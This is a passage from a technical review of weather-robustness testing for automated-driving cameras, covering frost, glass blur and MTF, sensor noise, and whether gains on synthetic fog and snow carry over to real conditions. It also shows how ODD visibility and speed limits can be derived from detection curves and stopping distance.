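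Benchmarks for laser scanners are ahead in this respect. *Robo3D* (2023) sets a snowfall-rate parameter to 0.5, 1.0 and 2.5 for light, moderate and heavy snow. In *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2022), the snowfall rate controls the size of the simulated flakes. But *Beyond the Snowflakes* (2026) points out that such simulations mainly model snow in the air and neglect how snow lying on objects and their surroundings changes their shape.

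Snow on the road can matter more than snow in the air. *SnowyLane* (2025) tested two approaches to lane detection on snow-covered rural roads, one using the road and the other using the posts beside it. Adding simulated snowfall made no significant difference to either approach, and one detector scored slightly better with it. The simulated snowfall may have been too easy a test. Either way, developers should test the depth and extent of snow on the road separately from snowfall.

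### Frost and the state of the lens

Frost on a camera depends on where the vehicle was parked as well as on the weather. A car left outside overnight may have an iced windscreen on a clear morning, while one from a heated garage has none. *Towards Dependable Optical Flow* (2024) describes frost as a cold-start condition, in which vehicles set off with partly frosted optics. PAS 1883 has a class for ice on the road but none for ice on a sensor, although it lets developers add temperature, humidity and freezing rain to an operational design domain.

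Ice can also form during operation. *CoInfra* (2025), a dataset from roadside sensors, includes a case of freezing rain in which ice severely degraded the camera images and laser returns. *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026) states that snow and ice can cover a lens completely and temporarily blind the camera.

The cause of a degraded image affects which safety analysis applies. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) sorts sensor faults by root cause. It counts condensation and raindrops on a lens as environmental and a broken lens as a hardware fault. On that principle, ice on the glass is environmental, but a broken heater that leaves it there is a hardware fault. A developer would need to consider both causes, since the image may look the same.

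The share of the picture that frost hides differs from the share of the glass it covers, which is the obvious scale for frost. Suppose a camera sits 5 cm behind the windscreen and has a lens opening 3 mm wide. A grain of ice 1 mm across blocks at most a ninth of the light from any distant point, but it affects a patch of the view about 4.6 degrees wide, or roughly 180 pixels at 40 pixels per degree. The grain therefore appears as a large, faint smudge, whereas a continuous layer of ice can hide everything behind it.

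A better measure is how much light and detail reach each part of the image. An engineer can measure this by photographing a test chart through clean and iced glass. The engineer should also record where the ice is, because a small patch blocking the view of the road ahead matters more than a large one blocking the sky.

The severity of ImageNet-C frost does not measure how much of the lens is covered. Even at level 5, the original image keeps 60% of its weight at every pixel, so the corruption cannot represent an opaque patch on an otherwise clear lens. Oei and colleagues improved the frost by making it change smoothly from frame to frame and giving the left and right cameras different patterns, but it still comes from stored pictures, with no measured thickness or coverage.

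Datasets of dirty lenses come closer to the conditions of a working camera. *Occluded nuScenes* (2025) adds dirt, water blur, scratches and soiling patterns to pictures from a driving dataset, with three severity levels for dirt and water blur. The program simulates dirt by dividing the picture into a 10 by 10 grid and placing patches at random within each cell. This spreads the dirt across the frame, whereas ice that a wiper has partly cleared would leave whole areas clean.

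A car can remove ice, so the time this takes matters as well as how much of the view the ice covers. For example, melting a layer of ice 0.1 mm thick from 10 square centimetres of glass at −10 °C takes about 33 joules. Warming the glass behind it to 0 °C takes about 105 more if the glass is 5 mm thick. A 10-watt heater would need at least 14 seconds, and longer in practice because wind carries heat away. A developer could therefore state a frost limit as a condition on the vehicle, such as the largest share of the view that may be blocked when it sets off.

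*Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and Hodge, 2025) proposes a way to find robustness requirements. Domain, sensor and safety experts would list what can degrade a camera and combine that list with the operational design domain. It is a position paper, so it gives no tested limits for frost.

### Glass blur and the modulation transfer function

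Glass blur can represent several physical conditions. Condensation scatters light over a wide angle, so it lowers contrast and blurs detail. Scratches smear bright lights into streaks, and water drops act as small lenses that displace parts of the scene. *Simulating Refractive Distortions and Weather-Induced Artifacts for Resource-Constrained Autonomous Perception* (2025) attributes similar distortions to cheap dashcam lenses and turbulent air, and imitates them by shifting pixels according to a map. A real pane usually bends neighbouring rays by nearly the same amount, whereas the glass blur program moves each pixel independently.

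Optical engineers describe the loss of detail with the modulation transfer function (MTF), the share of contrast that survives at each spatial frequency. If a test chart has stripes of brightness 0.2 and 0.8, and they differ by 0.3 in the picture instead of 0.6, the MTF at that stripe width is 50%. Fine stripes lose more contrast than coarse ones, so the MTF is a curve rather than a single number.

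For the bell-curve smoothing that the glass blur program uses, the formula is

$$\mathrm{MTF}(f)=e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2f^2}$$

where σ is the smoothing width in pixels and *f* is the number of stripe pairs per pixel. The finest pattern a sensor can record has one pair every two pixels, which engineers call the Nyquist frequency. At half that frequency, each pair covers four pixels. Because the program smooths the image twice, the surviving contrast is the square of the MTF.

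| Glass blur level | Smoothing width | Contrast left, 4-pixel stripe pairs | Contrast left, 20-pixel stripe pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 pixels | 30% | 95% |
| 2 | 0.9 pixels | 14% | 92% |
| 3 | 1.0 pixel | 8% | 91% |
| 4 | 1.1 pixels | 5% | 89% |
| 5 | 1.5 pixels | 0.4% | 80% |

These figures leave out the random swapping of pixels between the two rounds of smoothing. An MTF cannot fully describe the swapping, which scrambles detail as well as weakening it, so a real lens with the same MTF as glass blur at level 3 would produce a different picture. None of the windscreen studies below converts the benchmark's levels into an MTF.

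Even dry, undamaged windscreens blur images slightly, and the blur varies from one windscreen to another. According to Wolf, Braun and Ulrich (2024), in *Optical aberrations in autonomous driving*, this blur did not matter for standard car cameras because it was narrower than a pixel. Telephoto cameras, which enlarge distant objects, make it wider than a pixel. A network trained on images from a few test cars may then receive blurrier images in production cars with different windscreens.

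*Windscreen Optical Quality for AI Algorithms* (2023) shows mathematically that the modulation transfer function (MTF) cannot be used for a windscreen alone, because the glass and the camera lens form one optical system. Windscreen makers therefore cannot just guarantee a minimum MTF. The paper also finds that refractive power, the industry's main measure, cannot capture the relevant properties of the glass.

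A single point on the MTF curve is also a weak predictor of a network's performance. *Sensitivity analysis of AI-based algorithms for autonomous driving on optical wavefront aberrations* (2023) simulated many windscreens and concluded that the MTF at half the Nyquist frequency is not a sufficient safety criterion. One reason may be that two windscreens can preserve the same contrast at that frequency but differ in coarser or finer detail. The Strehl ratio, which compares the area under the whole MTF curve with that of a perfect lens, predicted performance better.

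Measuring an MTF is costly, but *Automatic Estimation of Modulation Transfer Functions* (Bauer, Volchkov and colleagues, 2018) describes a network that estimates it from ordinary photographs. The network gives separate estimates for different parts of the picture and works on lenses that were not in its training data. It might also help to grade a wet or scratched windscreen, but it was developed for camera lenses, so a developer would have to test that use first.

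### Where sensor noise comes from

A sensor counts light. Each photon it detects frees an electron, and photons arrive at random, so a pixel that collects *N* electrons on average varies by about √*N* from one exposure to the next. This is photon noise, also called shot noise. Read noise adds a roughly constant error of *r* electrons. The total is

$$\sigma_e=\sqrt{N+r^2}$$

The camera then multiplies the signal to fill the range from 0 to 255. If white corresponds to *F* electrons, a pixel at brightness *v*, between 0 and 1, has a noise in pixel values of

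$$\sigma=\frac{255}{F}\sqrt{vF+r^2}$$

In poor light, the sensor collects fewer electrons, so the camera first lengthens the exposure, which collects more light but adds motion blur. A car at 50 km/h travels 44 cm in 32 milliseconds, which is close to the longest exposure possible at 30 frames per second. The camera then raises the gain, the factor by which it multiplies the signal. This brightens the picture and amplifies the noise with it.

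The table applies the formula to an invented but plausible sensor with a read noise of 3 electrons. At 2,000 lux, the lower limit for daytime in PAS 1883, the sensor collects 10,000 electrons from a white surface in 4 milliseconds. The other rows use a 32-millisecond exposure. PAS 1883 defines night as less than 1 lux.

| Light | Electrons at white | Noise in a dark area (*v* = 0.05) | Noise in a bright area (*v* = 0.8) |
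|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 lux | 10,000 | 0.6 | 2.3 |
| 16 lux | 640 | 2.6 | 9.1 |
| 4 lux | 160 | 6.6 | 18.7 |
| 1 lux | 40 | 21.1 | 40.8 |

Processing inside the camera changes this pattern. Most cameras apply a tone curve that brightens dark areas. A typical curve, which raises brightness to the power 1/2.2, multiplies noise by about 2.3 in the dark area and halves it in the bright one. At 16 lux, the noise becomes about 5.9 in the dark area and 4.7 in the bright one, so the dark area is now noisier. The camera also fills in missing colours from neighbouring pixels, which turns single speckles into small blotches. Noise reduction then removes some of the noise along with fine detail. ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise is equally strong at every brightness and independent for every pixel, so it does not closely resemble the noise in either the raw signal or the finished picture.

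### ImageNet-C noise in pixel values

Multiplying ImageNet-C's noise settings by 255 converts them to the usual 0–255 pixel scale. The last row shows the average change in real pictures, calculated from the peak signal-to-noise ratios that Becker and colleagues measured. Clipping makes this change smaller than the setting, especially at high noise levels.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
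|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting, 0 to 1 scale | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Setting, 0 to 255 scale | 20 | 31 | 46 | 66 | 97 |
| Measured change | 19 | 29 | 41 | 56 | 75 |

In their driving study, Priyadershi and Frtunikj describe their mildest noise, 10 on this scale, as typical for a camera sensor. That is high for daylight. Oei and colleagues estimated the noise in daytime street photographs from KITTI, and in the noisiest tenth it ranged from 2.4 to 3.5, presumably on the same scale. Level 1 is therefore about six times as strong as the noise in the noisiest of those photographs.

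The figure of 10 is more plausible at night. On the example sensor, it corresponds to a street lit at between 4 and 16 lux. Before any noise reduction, level 1 of ImageNet-C would correspond to between 1 and 4 lux, and level 5 to less than 1 lux. Priyadershi and Frtunikj attribute the value of 10 to read noise, but on this sensor read noise alone is below 0.1 by day and reaches 10 only at about 2 lux. These figures would differ on another sensor, so no noise level corresponds to a single lux value.

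Shot noise is easier to convert to a light level because its setting has a physical meaning. Oei and colleagues use a value of 23, which means that a white pixel collects 23 electrons on average. The example sensor would collect that many at about 0.6 lux. However, Oei and colleagues chose the value to produce a certain structural similarity (SSIM), not from a measured light level.

A developer can avoid the conversion by measuring the actual camera's noise. Filming a chart of grey patches at several light levels gives the noise at each brightness, exposure and gain. The developer can then add matching noise to raw sensor data, before the camera's software applies its tone curve and noise reduction, and report the results by light level in lux.

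## Do results on synthetic weather hold in real weather?

Synthetic test results can match real weather in one respect and not in another. Suppose synthetic snow lowers the scores of two detectors by 10 and 20 points, and real snow lowers them by 25 and 40. The synthetic test ranks the detectors correctly by loss but underestimates both losses by at least half. Training on synthetic snow might also recover 8 points in the synthetic test but none in real snow.

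A developer choosing between two detectors only needs their ranking to hold in real weather, and one deciding whether to train on synthetic snow needs the gain to carry over. Setting an operating limit is more demanding because the size of the performance loss must match, and any error in it becomes an error in the limit.

### The dispute over image classifiers

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Some conditions were synthetic, including 38 corruptions such as fog, snow and Gaussian noise. Others used unmodified photographs that differed naturally from the ImageNet test set.

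A model that is more accurate on ImageNet is usually more accurate on other photographs too, so they subtracted that advantage. For each new test set, they fitted a curve β to the results of 78 ordinary models. The curve predicts a model's accuracy on the new set from its accuracy on the standard one. The effective robustness of a model *f* is its distance above the curve:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\big)$$

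If ordinary models with 80% accuracy on ImageNet usually reach 68% on the new photographs, a model with the same ImageNet accuracy that reaches 71% has an effective robustness of 3 points.

Among the models with special training or extra data, Taori and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.24 between effective robustness to corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set. Either measure therefore accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. Most methods that helped with corruptions did little to improve robustness on the natural test sets.

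Hendrycks and colleagues disagreed in *The Many Faces of Robustness*. They searched Flickr for ImageNet category names plus the word "blurry" and collected 1,000 photographs from 100 categories. The table compares models' error rates on these photographs with their average error rates on the four kinds of blur in ImageNet-C (defocus, glass, motion and zoom). All the models are versions of ResNet-50.

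| Training | Error, synthetic blur | Error, real blur | Improvement, synthetic | Improvement, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 65% | 58.7% | – | – |
| Repainted pictures | 61% | 56.7% | 4 points | 2.0 points |
| ImageNet-21K pretraining | 59% | 54.8% | 6 points | 3.9 points |
| DeepAugment | 55% | 54.2% | 10 points | 4.5 points |
| AugMix | 54% | 54.4% | 11 points | 4.3 points |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 45% | 51.7% | 20 points | 7.0 points |
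| Adversarial training | 74% | 71.6% | −9 points | −12.9 points |

The nine versions of ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and colleagues tested ranked in nearly the same order on synthetic and real blur, with a rank correlation of about 0.95 between the two error rates. Only part of the gains on synthetic blur carried over to real blur. DeepAugment combined with AugMix kept about a third of its improvement, while pretraining kept nearly two thirds. AugMix beat pretraining by 5 points on synthetic blur but by only 0.4 points on real blur, or four photographs out of 1,000. The Flickr photographs have no sharp originals, so the accuracy lost to real blur cannot be compared with the accuracy lost to synthetic blur.

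These results are compatible with the correlation of 0.24 because the two groups tested different things. Taori and colleagues averaged results across many corruptions and compared the average with performance on ordinary photographs, not chosen for bad weather or blur. Hendrycks and colleagues compared synthetic blur with real blur. They also used plain error rates, without subtracting the advantage of models that are better on all pictures. A training method can help with blurred photographs without helping with a new collection of sharp ones.

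Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that ImageNet-C is a good proxy for real-world robustness in general, but their evidence supports this only for blur. They had no photographs of real fog, snow or frost, and real fog differs from ImageNet-C fog in ways that may not apply to blur.

Both groups found some benefit from pretraining on more data. In Taori and colleagues' tests, networks pretrained on a billion Instagram pictures had an effective robustness of 1.5 points on ImageNetV2, but one pretrained on 300 million pictures from Google scored slightly below zero. The corruption results for DINOv3 and Saxena and colleagues' vision-language models come from synthetic tests, so they don't show how well such models perform in recorded fog or snow.

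### Five detectors in recorded weather

Two datasets of recorded weather recur in this research. ACDC, the Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences, contains street scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Each is paired with a clear-weather view of the same place from another drive, so the buildings and road match but the traffic does not. *Seeing Through Fog*, which Bijelic and colleagues released in 2020, contains drives through bad weather in northern Europe, recorded with cameras, laser scanners, radar and other sensors.

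*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* used ACDC to test five detectors trained only on clear daytime images. The training set had 12,424 images from BDD100K, a large American driving dataset, and another 3,563 formed the clear-weather test set. The ACDC test set had 490 images in fog, 496 in snow, 487 at night and 1,661 in rain. The score is mAP at an overlap threshold of 0.5, averaged over cars, buses, trucks and people.

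| Detector | Clear score | Fog score | Change in fog | Change in snow | Change at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.602 | 0.608 | +0.9% | −23.5% | −57.5% |
| YOLOv8m | 0.670 | 0.669 | −0.2% | −23.3% | −52.8% |
| YOLO11m | 0.682 | 0.688 | +0.9% | −24.4% | −53.6% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.559 | 0.600 | +7.2% | −16.1% | −50.4% |
| DETR | 0.280 | 0.271 | −3.0% | −24.4% | −62.9% |

The paper reports the three increases in fog as a loss of 0%, because its formula replaces every negative loss with zero. The increases in the table come from the paper's per-class scores. Fog cannot have made the objects easier to see, so if Faster R-CNN scored 7% higher in fog, the foggy pictures must have been easier in some other respect.

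The two datasets differ in location, cameras and traffic as well as weather. BDD100K shows American roads and ACDC mostly Swiss ones. A change of place alone can have a large effect. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise types of shop from storefront pictures taken in North America, a normally trained network got 27.2% wrong there and 56.7% wrong in France. The changes in the table therefore combine the effect of weather with the effect of changing datasets, and changing datasets can make results better or worse. The study did not test on labelled clear-weather views from ACDC, which would have helped to separate the two effects.

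The scores for individual classes are more useful than the average. In fog, all five detectors got worse at finding people, by 9% to 13%. The average obscures this drop because every detector scored higher on buses in fog than in clear weather, and buses count as much as cars in the average, although the foggy pictures contain 23 buses and 2,134 cars.

In snow, the loss was at most 0.5% for cars but between 45% and 66% for buses. For YOLO11m, buses and trucks account for about nine tenths of the overall loss. The snowy pictures contain only 68 buses, and it is hard to see why falling snow would hide a bus but not a car. Unfamiliar Swiss buses are at least as likely an explanation as the snow.

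Darkness lowered detection scores more than fog or snow did, and this conclusion is safer. All five detectors lost at least half of their score, and scores fell for every class, including a drop of 22% to 34% for cars. The exact size of the loss is uncertain, partly because the night pictures contain only 22 trucks.

Faster R-CNN lost the smallest share of its score in snow, but its score there (0.470) was still lower than those of YOLOv8m (0.514) and YOLO11m (0.516), so the smaller loss gives a developer little reason to prefer it. DETR's results are weak evidence about transformers in general. Its clear-weather score was half that of the next-weakest detector, possibly because the study used the same learning rate for all five.

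### Confidence in real weather

The same study measured whether the detectors' confidence could be trusted. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the typical gap between a detector's confidence and its actual success rate. To calculate it, the researchers sorted the predicted boxes into bins by confidence and compared the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct boxes:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

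Here |*B*ₘ| is the number of boxes in bin *m* and *N* is the total number of boxes. If a detector is 90% confident in a group of boxes and 60% of them are correct, that group has a gap of 0.3.

| Detector | Clear | Fog | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.016 | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.014 |
| YOLOv8m | 0.020 | 0.013 | 0.017 | 0.014 |
| YOLO11m | 0.021 | 0.019 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.202 | 0.244 | 0.237 | 0.256 |
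| DETR | 0.438 | 0.531 | 0.539 | 0.579 |

In fog, DETR's confidence differed from its accuracy by more than 50 percentage points on average, as measured by expected calibration error (ECE). ECE does not show the direction of the gap, but at most 40% of DETR's boxes for any class were correct in fog, so its confidence must have been much too high. Faster R-CNN also became less reliable in bad weather, but by a smaller amount.

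The low ECE values for the three YOLO detectors are less reassuring than they look, because ECE covers only the boxes a detector draws, not the objects it misses. At night YOLO11m found 36% of the people, compared with 55% in clear daylight, yet its ECE improved. A detector can also get a low ECE if it draws many boxes with near-zero confidence and nearly all of them are wrong.

### A camera model that failed in fog

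Hamilton and Heckman (2026), in *Weather-Robust Scene Semantics with Vision-Aligned 4D Radar*, report a far worse result for a camera in real weather. Their models describe a scene in words, for example that a sedan is 13 metres ahead. They scored only whether the descriptions named the right types of object, using F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. The camera model scored 0.04 in fog and 0.07 in light snow. More than 90% of the object types it named in those conditions were not in the scene. The radar models scored above 0.44 in every condition.

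This camera model was a small vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, rather than an ordinary object detector, and it took its image features from a ResNet-18 network. The radar models had an extra stage that trained their encoder to reproduce the features that SigLIP, a strong pretrained image encoder, computes from camera images. The camera model had no such stage and did not use SigLIP's features directly.

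Hamilton and Heckman also trained it on only 12 recordings from the K-Radar dataset, with about 7,500 frames in total. Eight of the 12 were at night, and none showed fog or light snow. They tested each condition on a single recording. The fog recording was a daytime drive on a mountain road, and the training set had only one mountain drive.

They describe the camera result as a measure of how well the language model handles a familiar kind of input, not as a controlled comparison of sensors. It shows that a weakly trained camera model can fail badly in unfamiliar conditions and keep naming objects that are not there, but not how much worse a well-trained detector performs in fog. Neither this study nor the ACDC study relates its scores to visibility in metres, so the fog in one may also have been much thicker than in the other.

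### Training on synthetic fog and testing in real fog

In the largest experiment, training on synthetic fog brought no gain until the detectors had also trained on real fog. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, added synthetic fog to 270,000 pictures from the Waymo Open Dataset. In one version of the training set, every picture had a visibility of 150 metres, and another version mixed five visibilities from 50 to 300 metres. They trained Faster R-CNN on each version and on the original clear pictures, then tested all three networks on synthetic fog and on 1,140 real foggy pictures from *Seeing Through Fog*.

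| Training pictures | mAP, synthetic fog (150 m) | mAP, real fog |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.264 | 0.065 |
| Fog at 150 m | 0.319 | 0.063 |
| Fog at 50 to 300 m | 0.319 | 0.059 |

Training on fog raised the score by 21% in synthetic fog, but in real fog both fog-trained networks did slightly worse than the one trained without fog. Training on Multifog KITTI, an older set of synthetic fog images, gave no gain in real fog either.

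Mohamed and Huang then trained the networks further on real fog, using about 800 pictures from *Seeing Through Fog* and keeping about 170 for the test. The networks that had first trained on synthetic fog scored between 0.236 and 0.249, worse than the 0.255 of a network trained without it. They overtook that network only when the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the network, was ten times higher.

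Training on Multifog KITTI gave the best result, 0.267, a gain of about 0.012. The best network trained on the new Waymo fog gained about half as much. The network without synthetic fog is shown only at the normal learning rate, so some of the gain may be due to the higher rate. A difference this small on about 170 test pictures is weak evidence in any case.

Mohamed and Huang found that training on more realistic-looking fog did not improve a detector's performance in real fog. They showed 22 people pairs of pictures with fog of the same visibility, one from their program and one from Multifog KITTI, and the participants judged the new fog more realistic in 93% of 440 comparisons. The researchers then produced both kinds of fog from the same depth estimates and used them to train a detector for real fog. It scored 0.259 and 0.272 with the new fog and 0.279 with the older method, differences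 within the variation between training runs. People judge fog partly by its colour and by whether the sky looks right, but a detector may not need either to recognise a car.

Synthetic fog has helped more with semantic segmentation. Hahner and colleagues took networks trained on clear-weather Cityscapes images, fine-tuned them on synthetic fog, and tested them on real fog. The table shows mean intersection over union for the best version of each network.

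| Network | Real test set | Clear training only | With synthetic fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefineNet | Foggy Driving (101 pictures) | 44.3% | 50.7% |
| RefineNet | Foggy Zurich (40 pictures) | 34.6% | 42.7% |
| BiSeNet | Foggy Driving | 27.2% | 35.2% |
| BiSeNet | Foggy Zurich | 16.1% | 30.9% |

The gains on real fog are real, but it is less certain that the synthetic fog caused them. The best results came from the thinnest synthetic fog, with a visibility of about 600 metres for the rendered scenes, while fog at 100 or 50 metres sometimes left a network worse than training on clear images alone. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from training on additional street scenes. Training a network further on the same rendered scenes without fog would test this, but Hahner and colleagues do not report doing so.

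The gains were also uneven. Synthetic fog raised RefineNet's average score on Foggy Driving by more than 6 points, but buses and trains account for more than half of the improvement, and the score for people fell from 60.9% to 57.5%.

Differences between the training and test pictures may explain part of the gap between the two studies. Cityscapes and the Zurich test pictures come from the same part of Europe, so fog was one of the main things that changed. Mohamed and Huang's networks were trained on American roads and tested on northern European ones, with a different camera. Such a large change could easily hide a benefit from synthetic fog. Hahner and colleagues also found that rendered scenes could not replace real ones, because networks that learned street scenes only from rendered foggy pictures did not beat the clear-weather networks in real fog.

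Adding sensor noise, which most fog simulators leave out, may make synthetic fog slightly better for training. *SynFog* describes a fog-removal network trained on synthetic fog with and without simulated noise. Training with the noise raised the mAP of a detector run on the defogged images from 69.5% to 71.5% on Foggy Zurich and from 54.7% to 55.5% on *Seeing Through Fog*.

### Snow and darkness

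There is less evidence for snow, and it is mixed. *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix* (2025) used an image generator that follows written instructions to turn ordinary driving pictures into foggy, snowy, rainy and night-time ones. The generator often added things that weren't in the originals. The researchers discarded the faulty pictures, which left 2,981 foggy and 3,799 snowy versions from a pool of 7,083 pictures. Adding the generated pictures to the training set raised some detectors' scores in fog and snow and lowered others, by about 0.02 or less. Faster R-CNN's score for pedestrians rose by 0.07 at night and in rain.

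Training on synthetic darkness helped detectors at night in one study but not in another. In *Vision in adverse weather* (2022), a study of racing cars, four detectors gained an average of 42.7 points of mAP on real night pictures after training on synthetic night scenes and synthetic drops on the lens. Vinaykumar and Kamasani's drone detectors gained nothing at night from training on synthetic darkness.

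The method of making synthetic pictures probably matters. The racing study used CycleGANs, networks that learn the look of a condition from real pictures of it, so its synthetic night pictures already contained information about real nights. Vinaykumar and Kamasani darkened their pictures with a formula. A racetrack also varies much less than the places where a drone might search for people. The comparison suggests that real pictures of the condition, even unlabelled ones, may help a developer more than a better formula would if they are taken with the camera and in the place the system will use.

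### Synthetic and real losses for the same model

Very few studies measure how much performance the same model loses in both synthetic and real weather. The most closely matched comparison is Segonne and Duthon's fog-chamber experiment, which kept the people, street scene and camera the same, so little except the fog could differ. Results for fog made of real droplets and computer-generated fog agreed closely, but only at short range.

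Mohamed and Huang's results allow a second comparison, on actual roads. Their network trained on clear pictures scored 0.335 in clear weather, 0.264 in synthetic fog at 150 metres (a 21% loss) and 0.065 in real fog (an apparent 81% loss).

Most of that gap is probably not due to fog. A network trained on about 800 real foggy pictures reached 0.255 on others from the same dataset, so many of the objects were still visible enough to detect. The network trained on Waymo pictures had trouble with the new roads, camera and labels as well as the fog, and the figures do not separate their effects. A developer who took 81% as the effect of fog would set far too strict a limit, but using 21% might make the limit too loose.

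Michaelis and colleagues reduced this problem by staying within one dataset, BDD100K. They trained Faster R-CNN on clear daytime pictures and tested it on clear, rainy, snowy and night pictures. They conclude that detectors which improve on the synthetic benchmark also improve in real rain, snow and fog. The rain and snow results come from pictures of real weather, but the fog result comes from Foggy Cityscapes, whose fog is computed, so it compares one synthetic fog with another.

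ACDC would allow a more direct test. Researchers could add synthetic fog or snow to its clear photograph of a place, then compare a detector's loss on that picture with its loss on the photograph taken there in real fog or snow. Both pictures would show the same place, though with different traffic. To derive an operating limit from the results, researchers would also need to know the visibility when each foggy photograph was taken.

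## How are weather limits and required performance set?

A weather limit for a camera system should specify both the conditions in which the system may operate and how well it has to perform in them. For example, a minimum visibility of 100 metres should be paired with a required detection rate, such as 99%, measured in those conditions. According to *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024), a developer must define both the circumstances and the sufficient level of robustness to show that a system is robust. ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard on AI terms, defines robustness as maintaining performance "under any circumstances", but no camera network can do that in thick enough fog, so in practice the circumstances have to be limited.

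### Weather in an operational design domain

PAS 1883 provides a vocabulary for that boundary, including metres of visibility for fog and visibility classes for snowfall. Under Khastgir's rules, allowing a broad category means accepting everything in it, so a developer who allows "fog" without a visibility figure commits the system to fog of any density. A rainfall limit must also state the period and area over which the rain is averaged, because a cloudburst over the car can be much heavier than the district average.

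Limits can depend on one another. In one of Khastgir's examples, a system may drive at 70 mph in dry weather but only 40 mph in rain. A checklist with one row per condition cannot express this, so the specification also shows how to write an operational design domain (ODD) as a set of sentences.

The specification contributed to an international standard, ISO 34503, published as ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023). The British Standards Institution then turned its document into a guide to ISO 34503, BSI's *PAS 1883:2025* (2025). ISO 34503 distinguishes the conditions a system is designed for from those in the place where it will drive and those around the vehicle at a given moment. Suppose a system is designed for visibility of at least 100 metres, and its route crosses a valley where fog sometimes cuts visibility to 40 metres. The system then needs a safe response, such as slowing down or stopping,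 and must detect that visibility is approaching the limit early enough to carry out that response.

The ISO standard lets the manufacturer set the boundary, which may include a duration, such as up to two minutes of heavy rain. Testing should cover operation inside, across and outside the boundary, but the standard contains no basic test procedures or requirements for monitoring the weather. The format makes a limit clear but provides no evidence that the limit is safe, so Waymo's California filing, which allows all fog, and one that requires at least 300 metres of visibility could both follow it correctly.

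### What the safety standards and UN rules require

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when fog hides a pedestrian from a camera that is working as designed. Developers who follow it identify the conditions that can trigger such failures and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, they improve the system or restrict its use. They also have to search for dangerous situations that nobody has thought of yet. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends this approach to AI components and their training data.

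Neither document sets a required detection rate for pedestrians in fog. Developers must choose and justify their own acceptance criteria. Shahbeigi and colleagues also object that existing frameworks, including ISO 21448, do not specify a systematic way to find the full range of degraded conditions. A developer could therefore follow the process carefully and still overlook a condition such as frost.

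UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, requires a system with a top speed of 60 km/h to have a forward detection range of at least 46 metres. The manufacturer must also have a strategy, such as slowing down or returning control to the driver, for weather that shortens this range. The regulation does not set a minimum visibility, so the manufacturer has to work out when fog has reduced the range too far.

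### From stopping distance to a speed limit in fog

A car has to detect an obstacle while it still has room to stop. With speed *v*, reaction time *r* and braking deceleration *a*, the stopping distance is

$$d=vr+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 25 m/s (90 km/h), with a reaction time of 1 second and braking at 6 m/s², the car travels 25 metres before it brakes and 52 metres while braking, a total of about 77 metres. According to the fog formula, an object 77 metres away keeps about 10% of its contrast when visibility is 100 metres and about 32% when it is 200 metres.

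Whether 10% is enough depends on the detector, so the developer has to measure the share of pedestrians it finds as contrast falls. The figures below are invented to show the method.

| Contrast kept | Pedestrians detected |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99.5% |
| 40% | 99% |
| 30% | 98% |
| 20% | 93% |
| 10% | 75% |
| 5% | 40% |

At 90 km/h and a visibility of 100 metres, this detector would miss a quarter of pedestrians at the last point where the car could still stop for them. If the requirement is to find 99%, the detector needs 40% of the contrast. An object keeps that much up to a distance of about 31% of the visibility. Solving the stopping formula for *v* turns this distance into a maximum speed:

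$$v=a\left(\sqrt{r^2+\frac{2d}{a}}-r\right)$$

| Visibility | Distance at which 40% of contrast remains | Top speed, braking at 6 m/s² | Top speed, braking at 2.5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 15 m | 32 km/h | 24 km/h |
| 100 m | 31 m | 51 km/h | 36 km/h |
| 200 m | 61 m | 78 km/h | 55 km/h |
| 300 m | 92 m | 100 km/h | 69 km/h |

The last column is for a slippery road. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) gives friction coefficients of 0.70 to 0.80 for dry asphalt and 0.1 to 0.6 for wet or icy asphalt. A coefficient of 0.25 allows braking at about 2.5 m/s², which lengthens the stopping distance at 90 km/h to 150 metres. Fog with 200 metres of visibility on such a road is about as demanding as fog with 100 metres on a dry one. Bad weather often reduces visibility and increases stopping distance at the same time, so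 a limit based only on the camera would be too lenient.

Reaction time also affects stopping distance. Vassilev and colleagues cite average reaction times of 0.82 to 0.93 seconds for automated vehicles in California, with a standard deviation of 0.54 seconds for one group. At 90 km/h, an extra half second adds 12.5 metres.

The developer could enter the result in the ODD as a conditional limit, for example a top speed of 50 km/h on dry roads when visibility is between 100 and 200 metres. The top speed for each visibility band is based on the lowest visibility in that band.

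The calculation is only as accurate as the detection curve. A pedestrian's clothing and size in the image also affect detection, so engineers should measure the curve at each stopping distance with realistically dressed pedestrians.

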